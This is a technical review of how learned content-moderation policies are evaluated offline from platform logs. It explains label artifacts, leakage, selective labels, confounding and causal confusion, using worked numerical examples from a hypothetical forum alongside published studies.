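# Offline evaluation of learned moderation policies: label artifacts, shortcuts and off-policy estimates

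## Moderation policies, their logs and how they are scored

Content moderation is the work of deciding what happens to posts, comments and accounts on an online platform. Volunteers do it on small forums, and on the largest services human reviewers share it with software. A moderation policy is the rule behind those decisions. It takes what the platform knows about a post or conversation and returns an action, such as leaving it alone, warning the author, removing the post or escalating the case to someone with more time or authority. People can write the rule down, or a machine learning system can learn it from examples. (In everyday use "policy" often means a platform's published list of forbidden content. Here it means the rule that picks the action.)

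Learned policies are usually trained on examples from past moderation, and developers usually test them on the same kind of data. This is offline evaluation, which scores a policy on existing records without using it in live conversations. It is cheap and harms nobody, but it can be badly misleading. A policy can match the records almost perfectly and still fail in use, either because the recorded answers contain traces of the decisions that produced them (label artifacts) or because the records contain little information about actions nobody took.

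### What a policy chooses between

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated moderators five actions and ties each to a band of a harm score that runs from 0 to 1. The proportionate response is to do nothing up to 0.2, then a warning, a demotion (fewer people see the post) and a removal as the score rises, and a ban above 0.8. A rule that picks the action from the score alone is a complete moderation policy.

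The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) describes an unofficial "escalation ladder" in which human moderators start with mild steering, move on to threats and use disciplinary action last. The right action therefore depends on what a moderator has already tried, so a policy needs that history in its input. Timing also matters, because early or frequent interventions irritate people whose discussion was going well, while late ones let quarrels escalate.

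*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard formal definition, in which a policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $x$. A rigid rule puts all the probability on one action. A team of moderators is also a policy in this sense, but it usually spreads the probability over several actions. For example, the team might intervene in sixty of a hundred similar quarrels.

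### What a log contains

A moderation log is a record of past cases. For each case, a useful log includes the context (what the moderator could see), the action, the time of the action, and what happened afterwards. The time is needed to separate what the moderator could have known from what came later, because a policy can only use the former. The people or systems whose decisions the log records are called the logging policy.

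Public records fall well short of this. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, hosting services must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and online platforms also send these statements to a public Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the database's fields, which include the date of the post, the date of the decision, the type of restriction, the grounds, and whether automated means detected the content. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, relies on much the same fields. These fields partly cover context, action and time. But platforms have to report only restrictions, so the database has no entry for a post that a platform reviewed and left up. It also has no field for how the conversation continued.

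The database also records little about the reasons for decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) checked the database's format against ten questions that a reader would need answered to understand or challenge a decision. The format covers four in full, two in part and four not at all, and one of the missing four is why the matter was open to doubt. Of 25 real statements from 25 platforms, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking the results. Still, an evaluator would want to know why a moderator acted in one borderline case and not in the next. Platforms' internal logs are presumably more detailed.

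A hypothetical forum logs 10,000 threads. Some are heated when a moderator first sees them and the rest are calm. The moderator either intervenes or leaves each thread alone, and the log records whether it later turned hostile.

| Thread | Moderator's action | Threads | Turned hostile | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | Intervened | 900 | 378 | 42% |
| Heated | Left alone | 600 | 420 | 70% |
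| Calm | Intervened | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Calm | Left alone | 8,400 | 252 | 3% |
| All | | 10,000 | 1,052 | 10.5% |

For this table, we assume that within each group, heated or calm, the threads with and without an intervention are otherwise alike. The difference between 42% and 70% is then the true effect of intervening in a heated thread, and the difference between 2% and 3% is the true effect in a calm one. No real log guarantees this, but assuming it here gives us a correct answer to compare the scores against.

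### Two ways to learn from a log

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the logged action from the context. It is ordinary supervised learning in which the moderator's action is the label, the value that developers treat as the right answer for a case. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the method assumes an expert produced the data. On the forum's log, a cloned policy that always picks the more likely action would intervene in every heated thread, because moderators intervened in 60% of them, and in no calm thread.

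*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) trains a text classifier to read a comment, with up to three earlier ones, and predict whether a facilitator would speak next. Facilitators mostly steer discussions rather than police them, but like moderators they must choose whether to step in. Across five collections of discussions, 32% to 42% of the interventions that the classifier predicted matched a real one, and it caught 49% to 72% of the real ones. It is less clear what these modest scores imply about the quality of the classifier's decisions, since the experts surveyed in the same study also differed in how readily they would step in. The study scores the classifier on how well it imitates facilitators because the field has no reliable, standard way to measure whether a discussion went well.

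Offline reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes. The developer turns them into a reward, a number that measures how good each result was, and the algorithm uses only the fixed log to search for the policy with the highest total reward. The resulting policy can beat the moderators instead of copying them. However, as Murphy puts it, "we do not know the consequences of actions that were not taken". An ordinary reinforcement learner can try those actions during training and gather new data, but an offline learner can't.

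### Three scores that people confuse

Suppose a developer wants to know how good a new policy $\pi$ is. For case $i$, $x_i$ is the context, $a_i$ is the moderator's action, and $r_i(a)$ is the reward that the case would yield under action $a$. On the forum, a thread that stays civil earns 1 and a thread that turns hostile earns 0. For simplicity, we assume that $\pi$ picks one action per case.

Agreement with labels is the share of cases in which the policy picks the moderator's action:

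$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i) = a_i]$$

Average reward on logged cases is the mean of the logged rewards, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i(a_i)$. Over the whole log, it measures the moderators' decisions and does not depend on the new policy $\pi$. Developers can make it depend on $\pi$ by averaging only over cases where the policy and the moderator agree, but the result can be misleading.

Value is the average total reward that the policy would earn if the platform put it into use. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, define it as an expectation over the histories that the policy itself would produce, with the rewards of all steps added up. The forum has one decision per thread, so the value on these threads is

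$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i(\pi(x_i))$$

The formula differs from the average logged reward only in the action inside the brackets. This makes it hard to compute from the log, because $r_i(\pi(x_i))$ was never observed where the policy and the moderator chose different actions.

The policy that intervenes only in heated threads differs from the moderators in 700 cases: the 600 heated threads they left alone and the 100 calm ones they stepped into. The log doesn't record how those threads would have gone under the policy, but we can calculate this from the assumption under the table. Of the 600 heated threads, 42% would have turned hostile, which is 252 instead of the 420 in the log. Of the 100 calm ones, 3% would have, which is 3 instead of 2. The cases where the policy and the moderators agree add 378 and 252 hostile threads, for a total of 885. The policy's value is 0.912, compared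 with 0.895 for the moderators. The same arithmetic works for other policies.

| Policy | Agreement with moderators | Average reward where policy and log agree | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moderators' own | 100% | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Never intervene | 90% | 0.925 | 0.870 |
| Intervene in heated threads only | 93% | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Always intervene | 10% | 0.620 | 0.920 |

A developer can compute the second and third columns from any log, but the last one needs either the assumption or a live trial. The columns rank the policies very differently. Never intervening matches the moderators nine times in ten and appears to get better results than they do, yet it would leave the forum with 1,305 hostile threads instead of 1,052. It looks good because the threads that moderators left alone were mostly calm to begin with. Always intervening looks bad because the threads where moderators stepped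 in were more heated to begin with, but it has the highest value of the four policies.

That last result is a reason to be suspicious of the reward. It has no penalty for intervening, so the policy intervenes in 8,500 calm threads to spare 85 of them. A policy's value depends on which reward is chosen, and the simulation by Tessa and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. A rule that removed every post above a fixed harm threshold met the target for harm exactly. But when lost activity and engagement were also counted, its total loss was 0.645, worse than the 0.462 for no moderation.

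In some reinforcement learning work, the reward only measures agreement with a label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at Meta to judge whether content breaks a written rule. The simplest reward tried depended on whether the model matched the final label. Under that reward, performance soon stopped improving, and the model's written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. A high score on such a reward shows that the model matches the labels, but using reinforcement learning does not make that score an estimate of what happens to users.

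### A production case: Meta's review queue

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a narrower learned policy that Meta put into production. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million pieces of content a day for the company, a small part of what users posted. The policy decided which items they should review. In the terms above, it chose between escalating an item and leaving it up without review.

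The context for each item was a list of scores from many risk models, perhaps one for hate speech and another for nudity. The models used different scales, so the system converted each score into a predicted severity and kept the highest. A reviewer then set the true severity, which was zero for harmless content. The reward, which Meta calls integrity value, was severity multiplied by predicted future views plus a constant.

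This set-up is a contextual bandit, in which the system observes a context, picks an action, and learns the reward of that action only. If no one reviewed an item, its severity stayed unknown. The system therefore added a bonus to uncertain predictions so that reviewers would see some of those items and their reviews would improve later predictions. It updated its estimates every five minutes and gave old cases less weight, because violations change form as users learn to evade detection.

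Meta's engineers first built a simulator from a rolling 30 days of past data and used it to choose among algorithms and settings. The simulator predicted large gains. They then ran an A/B test, which splits live work between two systems, from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs chosen by the old ranking and 963,908 chosen by the bandit. With the same reviewer capacity, integrity value rose by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. The test therefore showed that the bandit helped, but the size of the gain remained quite uncertain even after about two million reviewed jobs. Integrity value is also a partly modelled outcome, because it depends on a forecast of views.

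Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, object to how the bandit explores. It sends an item to review when an optimistic estimate for that item justifies a review, without accounting for how the label could inform decisions on future posts. Their algorithm reserves some review capacity for labels that could inform those decisions. They support it with proofs and simulations but no live test. Both designs start from the fact that the policy in force determines which cases get a label.

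### Why medicine is the closest parallel

Few researchers have published off-policy evaluations of moderation, which estimate a new policy's value from data that a different policy produced. Medicine has many, along with well-documented failures, and its data have the same structure. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (2015) explains how severity alone can produce a spurious link between a treatment and a bad outcome.

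The forum has the same problem. Moderation reduces hostility in both heated and calm threads, but when the two groups are combined, 38% of the threads with an intervention turned hostile, against 7.5% of those without one. Moderation therefore seems to cause hostility, because moderators intervene more often in threads that are already heated.

Gottesman and colleagues found a version of this problem when they applied standard reinforcement learning to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive care, and many had died. The data included no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm had no evidence that doing little would be worse. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao,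 2026) adds that records capture doctors' reasons only incompletely. Moderation logs probably have the same gap, for instance when a moderator knows two users' history but doesn't record it.

The most important difference between moderation and healthcare is that platforms can often randomise treatment where hospitals cannot, which breaks the link between severity and treatment. Zhao draws a similar distinction within healthcare, where a phone-based programme can randomise its messages rapidly but doing the same with a high-risk treatment would be unethical. Sending a mild reminder in a tense thread is much closer to the phone message, and Meta's test shows that a platform can try out a ranking of review work at scale. However, platforms should not randomise their responses to credible threats of violence.

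Other differences make moderation harder to evaluate than medical treatment. Labelling something "hostile" is a judgement, unlike recording a death, and it may be made by the same moderators whose decisions are being tested. Some users also rewrite their posts to get past moderation, so a moderation log can become outdated faster than a hospital's records.

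## How moderation logs build the answer into the labels

The labels in a moderation log usually come from the people or systems whose decisions the log records. The log can therefore contain label artifacts, which are patterns that link a case to its label only because of how the data was made or stored. A model that learns an artifact will score well on held-out cases from the same log, because those cases have the artifact too. It loses this advantage in live use, where nobody has handled the case yet. Some artifacts put the answer into the model's input, and others make the label wrong.

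### When "harmful" means "removed"

Researchers use Conversations Gone Awry, a public collection of online discussions that begin politely, to test whether software can predict which ones will turn hostile. For the Reddit part, *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) took 6,842 conversations from ChangeMyView, a debating forum. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator eventually removed one of its comments under the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users".

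They chose this label because they worried that crowdworker labels, which the other part of the collection uses, might not capture the behaviour moderators care about in practice. They also acknowledge that some conversations may contain toxic comments that moderators never flagged. Those conversations can end up in the data as civil ones.

A model trained on these labels predicts whether a moderator will remove something. That target suits a tool that points moderators to threads they would want to see, which is what Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had in mind. But it doesn't work well for judging whether a new policy would do better than the moderators, because catching a vicious thread that they overlooked counts as a mistake.

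Factors other than content also affect whether a post gets removed. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes an experiment on Twitter in which reporting a hateful tweet made its deletion 66% more likely. Two equally hateful tweets can therefore get different labels because a user reported only one of them. *I Won the Election!* (2021) found similar inconsistencies in Twitter's warning labels. Some text tweets carried a warning while videos with the same information did not, and coverage varied between languages. In one case Twitter attached a warning by mistake, probably through automation.

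This artifact makes agreement with the labels look like accuracy. A policy that copies the moderators' oversights scores higher than one that applies the rule evenly. Once deployed, the higher-scoring policy repeats the platform's old decisions, probably faster and in larger numbers.

Developers can replace the moderators' actions with labels from someone else, but those labels will reflect the new labeller's habits. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares language models with human raters on Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news articles. The model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million comments and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. It flagged 65% of the comments that the human labels marked as toxic and 19% of the others. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. These rates imply that fewer than a quarter of the comments Haiku flagged were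 toxic according to the human labels. A policy trained on Haiku's labels would intervene far more often than one trained on the human labels, and each could score well against the labels it was trained on.

### Information from after the decision

Leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that will not exist when the decision has to be made. In the standard account, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman and colleagues define it as information about the target that the modeller could not legitimately use. They recommend managing the data in a disciplined way, then strictly separating learning from prediction. They also propose ways to detect leakage for modellers who had no control over how the data were collected, as is usually the case for researchers who work from a platform's log.

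Moderation software routinely produces such information. Once a moderator removes a comment, the software may replace its text with a placeholder. The moderator may add a note, and the author may file an appeal, which fills in another field. A log exported months later contains all of this alongside the original post. Suppose that moderators on the hypothetical forum left a note on each of the 1,000 threads where they intervened and on no others. A rule that intervenes wherever there is a note would agree with them 100% of the time, but it would never intervene in live use, because no thread would have a note when the rule had to decide.

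Some labels carry less obvious traces of earlier moderation decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network's "sexual-figurative" label typically arrived after a long delay. According to Bluesky's moderation report, this was because moderators mostly applied the label when users appealed after automated systems had misclassified figurative art. Similar art presumably kept the wrong label if its owner didn't appeal. Used as an input, the label would also reveal that an automated system had already acted and that a user had objected. Even the delay would be a clue, since long delays on Bluesky suggest that a human was involved.

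A thread's length can also leak its label. If moderators lock heated threads, those threads stop early, and a model can learn to associate short threads with hostility. It can't use this clue on a live thread, which is still growing and has no final length yet. The Wikipedia part of Conversations Gone Awry removes the clue by pairing each hostile conversation with a civil one of similar length. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also criticise earlier forecasting work for using input up to the moment of the event, as if the model could know when the event would come. Their own model makes a new forecast after every comment, and its warnings came on average three comments before the overtly toxic one.

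Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage more broadly, as any spurious link between inputs and target that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data. They sort it into eight types, and each has a plausible equivalent in moderation.

| Type of leakage | What it could look like with a moderation log |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a policy on the threads it was trained on |
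| Processing before the split | Copying rare threats to balance the data, then dividing it into training and test sets |
| Choosing features before the split | Using all threads, including test threads, to pick a list of warning words |
| Duplicates | The same spam message in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | A field that moderators fill in after removing a post |
| Temporal leakage | Training on June's posts and testing on May's |
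| Dependence between the sets | The same user's posts in both sets |
| Sampling bias | Testing only on posts that all reviewers agreed about |

Their example of an illegitimate feature comes from a study that predicted high blood pressure from records that listed the patients' blood-pressure drugs. A doctor had already made the diagnosis when prescribing the drug, so the prediction was trivial. Judging which features are legitimate requires knowledge of the field, so they don't divide that type any further.

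These errors are common in published research. By May 2024 the project had listed 41 papers that found errors in 648 studies across 30 fields, with leakage in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found leakage in all four that readers could not have detected from the papers alone. After they corrected it, the complex models' advantage disappeared in every case.

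*Controlling leaks*, an article on Statistics.com, suggests that if every entry in a log has a timestamp, software can exclude whatever arrived after the decision. This would catch notes and appeals, but not a comment whose text the software had overwritten while keeping the original date.

### Harmful and harmless examples from different places

A developer who needs examples of harmful posts may take them from a removal queue and collect harmless ones from a more convenient source. If the removals come mostly from political arguments and the harmless posts come from a gardening forum, a model can separate them by topic. It would score very well on held-out posts from the same two sources, but in use it would flag ordinary political comments and miss bullying on the gardening forum.

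The best-measured case comes from fake-news detection and applies to moderation only by analogy. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two groups share no subject categories, so an article's category is enough to determine its label. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

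Verma removed the categories, the agency's name and all duplicate articles, but the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The publishers' house styles still separated the two groups, and the difference was spread across too many words to delete. Verma also tested three models trained on this collection against LIAR, a separate benchmark of fact-checked claims. They ranked false claims above true ones only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which may explain part of the drop, but a model that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better.

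The Wikipedia part of *Conversations Gone Awry* shows how much work it takes to avoid this. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) used discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors debate changes to articles. They paired each conversation that ended in a personal attack with one that stayed civil on the same page, keeping the pair closest in time when several were possible, and discarded conversations without a partner. This left 1,270 conversations, and a later round of labelling raised the total to 4,188. Because both conversations in a pair come from the same page, a model gains little from learning that religion or politics starts fights. The Reddit part uses a similar control, with pairs drawn from the same top-level post.

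However, pairing makes hostile conversations as common as civil ones, while only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. This difference strongly affects precision, the share of alarms that are correct. People who read the openings of the Wikipedia conversations guessed the outcome correctly 72% of the time. Suppose a model is right about 72% of hostile threads and 72% of civil ones. On balanced data, 72% of its alarms are correct. On the hypothetical forum, where 1,052 of 10,000 threads turned hostile, it would raise about 757 correct alarms and 2,505 false ones, so only 23% would be correct. The balanced test is still useful for comparing models, but the precision it measures does not apply to a live forum.

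### Familiar posts and familiar users

People copy abusive messages and repost them with small changes. If a developer splits the log at random, one copy can land in the training data and another in the test data. The model can then classify the test copy by memorizing the training copy. Verma found 6,251 duplicates in the fake-news collection, and with those left in, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Exact matching is enough to find these duplicates, but it would miss an insult reposted with one word changed.

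Users cause a similar problem. A few people may account for many of a forum's removals, and their spelling or favourite topics can identify them. If their posts are in both the training and test sets, the model can learn to recognise them instead of hostility. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of tissue images that tested its model on patients whose other images were in the training data, although its claim was about new patients.

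Both problems inflate agreement on the test set. Whether that is misleading depends on how the policy will be used. A forum with a stable membership may want its policy to recognise repeat offenders, and in that case it is fair to include known users in the test. The same test would overstate how well the policy handles new accounts, which matters because a banned user can come back under another name. A random split also puts posts from the same harassment campaign in both the training and test sets, whereas a live policy has to deal with campaigns that started after its training ended.

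### Labels that exist only for reviewed content

On a large platform, most posts never get a human label. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) explains that reviewers receive their work from automated enforcement systems and user reports. Their labels then train the models inside those enforcement systems. If neither the systems nor users flag a kind of abuse, no reviewer labels it, and the next model has no examples of it to learn from.

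Researchers call these selective labels. Conversations Gone Awry has them too, even though its Wikipedia labels don't depend on any moderator. Attacks are rare, so Zhang and colleagues first used a toxicity classifier to find likely ones. They sent a conversation to annotators as a possible attack only if the classifier scored a later comment at least 0.6 out of 1, and they kept the 14% of these candidates that all three annotators judged to end in an attack. A polite insult with a low toxicity score would probably never have reached the annotators, so the dataset can't be used to test how well a model finds them.

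Developers usually deal with unreviewed posts in one of two ways, and each inflates a different score. Suppose a team receives 100,000 posts, reviews 5,000 and confirms 2,000 violations. The other 95,000 posts include 950 violations that nobody has seen. A new policy catches 1,800 of the confirmed violations and none of the unseen ones.

If the developer counts unreviewed posts as harmless, the policy's recall, the share of violations it catches, appears to be 90% when it is actually 61%. A better policy that also caught the unseen violations would have 950 correct detections counted as false alarms. If the developer drops the unreviewed posts instead, violations make up 40% of the test set, compared with about 3% of all posts. This inflates precision, just as a balanced dataset does.

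Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in 2017, in a paper on predictions for decisions such as bail. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person would commit a crime before trial, but the court can observe this only for defendants who are released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty with small loans. If a model would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows which of them was right, but if the model would approve a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment record. Uncertainty about the model's performance grows with the share of loans that the model would approve but the officer refused. A moderation policy that flags many posts outside the old review queue is therefore the hardest to evaluate, and it may also be the one that finds new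 kinds of harm.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, state the problem formally. Let $X$ be the recorded features of a case, $Y^*$ the true answer and $D$ the earlier decision, with $D = 1$ if it revealed the answer. In moderation, $D = 1$ means that someone reviewed the post. A developer wants the error rate of a model $f$ over all cases but can only compute it for the labelled ones:

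$$\Pr(f(X) \neq Y^*) \quad \text{versus} \quad \Pr(f(X) \neq Y^* \mid D = 1)$$

The simplest way to connect the two is to assume that $Y^*$ and $D$ are independent once $X$ is known. Reviewed and unreviewed posts with the same recorded features would then be equally likely to break the rules, so the developer could learn the violation rate for each kind of post from the reviewed cases and apply it to the rest. The assumption fails if reports depend on something outside the log, such as a private feud between two users. Even if it holds, the developer cannot learn the rate for a kind of post that reviewers never open, because the log has no labels for it.

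Chen and colleagues rely on differences between decision-makers instead. Their method requires that cases reach decision-makers effectively at random, that some decision-makers reveal more answers than others, and that the decision-maker's identity has no other influence on the recorded answer. Even then, an exact error rate requires a further condition, which is met, for example, if unrecorded information shifts every decision-maker's probability of acting by the same amount. Chen and colleagues call this a strong assumption that may often fail in practice.

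Without that condition, the data only give a range. Suppose a second team receives another 100,000 posts at random, reviews 20,000 of them and confirms 2,600 violations. Because the posts were assigned at random, both batches should contain about the same number of violations. The second team's count shows that there are at least 2,600. If every post it left unreviewed broke the rules, there would be 82,600, so the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose the platform also has good reason to believe that at most 2% of each team's unreviewed posts are violations. The maximum is then 3,900 based on the first team's data and 4,200 based on the second's, so the true number lies between 2,600 and 3,900, a narrower range than either team's data give alone.

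Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that gives a single estimate of a model's failure rate. It starts with the most lenient judge, who released the most defendants and therefore revealed the most outcomes. The model then picks more defendants to detain from those the judge released, until the release rate falls to the level of interest, and the evaluator counts how many of those still released committed a crime. Chen and colleagues object that the assumptions behind contraction do not determine the true failure rate, so any single estimate is likely to be biased. D'Amour adds that pooling the data from both arms of a randomised trial gives tighter bounds than a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker alone.

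It is less clear how well any of this works for moderation. Because violations are a matter of judgement, a team that opens more posts may also read the rules more strictly, and then the team's identity affects the label directly. The bounds D'Amour discusses also assume a decision about one case does not change the outcome of another, which is hard to believe for comments in the same thread. Reviewing a small random sample of all posts avoids much of the difficulty but takes reviewers' time.

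Another proposal, from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018), is to fill in some missing labels with the experts' own decision where experts decide similar cases the same way. If every moderator ignores birthday greetings, the greetings are very likely harmless. The method depends on the agreement coming from expertise, but moderators can also agree because they all overlook the same coded insult.

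### Harm that moderation prevented

To avoid copying moderators' decisions, a developer might label threads by what happened next, marking only those that turned hostile as needing intervention. This is reasonable for threads that moderators left alone, but it mislabels threads that stayed civil because a moderator intervened.

On the hypothetical forum, moderators intervened in 900 heated threads, and 522 of them stayed peaceful. Without intervention, 70% of the 900, or 630 threads, would have turned hostile, and only 378 did. The interventions therefore prevented hostility in 252 threads. (This assumes that intervening never provoked hostility in a thread that would otherwise have stayed peaceful. If it sometimes did, 252 is the net figure.)

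| Without intervention | With intervention | Threads | Label from the action | Label from the outcome | What the intervention did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 378 | Harmful | Harmful | Failed |
| Hostile | Peaceful | 252 | Harmful | Harmless | Prevented hostility |
| Peaceful | Peaceful | 270 | Harmful | Harmless | Was unnecessary |

The outcome label marks the interventions in all 522 peaceful threads as needless, although only 270 were. It marks interventions as justified only in the 378 threads where they failed. The action label errs in the opposite direction by marking all 900 interventions as correct.

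Outcome labels therefore inflate the score of policies that do nothing. In these 900 threads, never intervening would match the outcome label 58% of the time, and always intervening would match it 42% of the time. If the forum followed that ranking and stopped intervening, it would get 252 more hostile threads. The error grows as moderation improves, and if the moderators had calmed all 900 threads, never intervening would have scored 100%.

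Real interventions change what users do next, but by such different amounts that a developer can't correct every log by the same factor. In the studies Ofcom reviewed, prompts that asked Twitter users to reconsider a tweet reduced offensive tweets by 6%. When Facebook automatically removed comments, the users who wrote them broke fewer rules afterwards. But in the experiment with reported tweets, users who posted hateful tweets went on posting as before, even though Twitter deleted more of their tweets.

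Reading the threads more closely would not solve this either, because the 252 threads that moderators rescued look the same in the log as the 270 that never needed help. All of them were heated, received an intervention and stayed peaceful. The split can be estimated only because moderators also left 600 comparable heated threads alone.

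## What imitation and reinforcement learning learn from such labels

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the logged action, so the policy will learn a label artifact as readily as a real reason for acting. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward over a whole conversation, but it has the same goal as behaviour cloning if the reward is 1 for matching the label and the next comment comes from the log whatever the policy does. In that case, a near-perfect total reward shows only that the policy is an accurate classifier.

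### Why a label-matching reward produces a classifier

Take a logged thread with $T$ comments. At comment $t$, the policy $\pi$ sees the context $x_t$ and picks an action, and $a_t$ is the action the moderator took. The policy earns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so its total reward for the thread is

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\pi(x_t) = a_t]$$

This is a count of correct answers, and dividing it by $T$ gives the share of agreement with the moderators.

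Normally, reinforcement learning can favour an action for what it leads to later. Here it can't, because $x_{t+1}$ is the next comment in the log whether the policy warned the author, removed the post or did nothing. Each action affects only its own term in the sum, so the best policy maximises the terms one at a time:

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_a \Pr(a_t = a \mid x_t = x)$$

A policy rewarded for matching moderators' actions does best by choosing the action they most often took in each context, which is also what the most accurate possible classifier would predict. Discounting later rewards gives some comments more weight than others, but the policy still earns points only for matching the moderators' actions. A total of 49 out of 50 means 98% accuracy and doesn't measure whether the thread calmed down.

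Unequal rewards mostly move the classification threshold. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats hate-speech moderation as a contextual bandit, with example rewards of 1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one and 0.5 for blocking anything. If a post is harmless with probability $p$, publishing it earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average, which is more than the 0.5 for blocking it when $p$ is above two-thirds. The best policy under these rewards is therefore a hate-speech classifier with a cut-off at $p = 2/3$.

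Replaying the log also distorts the policy's input. Suppose the policy would have warned a user at comment 3, but the moderators waited until comment 8. People wrote comments 4 to 8 without a warning, so the policy has to respond to insults that its own warning might have prevented. It also loses a point for warning early. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving research, describes the same two problems with replayed driving data. Replay tests a policy in situations that the expert's actions created, and it often penalises reasonable alternatives to those actions.

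### The leaked note in numbers

The policy that intervenes wherever moderators have left a note matches all 10,000 logged decisions on the hypothetical forum and receives the maximum reward. An algorithm that maximises this reward therefore cannot do better by learning a different policy.

In live use, no note exists yet and the policy never acts, so 70% of the 1,500 heated threads and 3% of the 8,500 calm ones turn hostile. That makes 1,305 hostile threads, up from 1,052 under the moderators.

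A policy that never acts agrees with 90% of the log, so 90% is the baseline for judging the 100% score of the policy that reads notes. The policy that intervenes only in heated threads scores 93% and would cut hostile threads to 885, but a developer who picked the policy with the highest reward would choose the one that reads notes instead. If moderators kept making their own decisions alongside that policy after launch, agreement would fall from 100% to 90%, which the developer could mistake for a normal decline.

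Shortcuts that use information available at decision time are harder to notice than a field called "moderator note", which a careful team would probably catch. For example, moderators might remove 100 of 1,000 logged comments, in 20 separate runs of five. A policy that repeats the moderators' previous action would be wrong only on the first comment of each run and the first comment after it, which makes 40 errors, or 96% agreement. Once the policy is running, however, its input is its own previous action. It leaves the first comment up and then does the same with every other comment. Checking timestamps would not catch this shortcut, because the previous action does come before the decision.

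### Causal confusion

Researchers in imitation learning call this kind of failure causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Their standard example is a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images show the dashboard, the network can predict braking very well from a light that comes on when the driver brakes. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network itself brakes. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to learn from things like pedestrians, and it drives well. The moderator's note is much like the brake light, because it results from the action but the policy treats it as a cause.

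De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained one set of policies with the expert's previous action as an extra input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the game screen, and an otherwise identical set without it. Both sets reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse despite having lower held-out error.

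They also reprint driving results that a team led by Wang obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's recent path had a lower (better) validation perplexity than one that didn't, at 0.834 against 0.989. But it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. This matters for moderation because the right response to an insult can depend on whether a moderator has already warned the user, but the history that shows the warning also records the moderators' habits.

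The proposed remedy trains one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then identifies the subset the expert relies on, either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions or by running the resulting policies and measuring their reward. Neither is possible with the log alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no new data, but only because it assumes in advance that the misleading input is the previous action.

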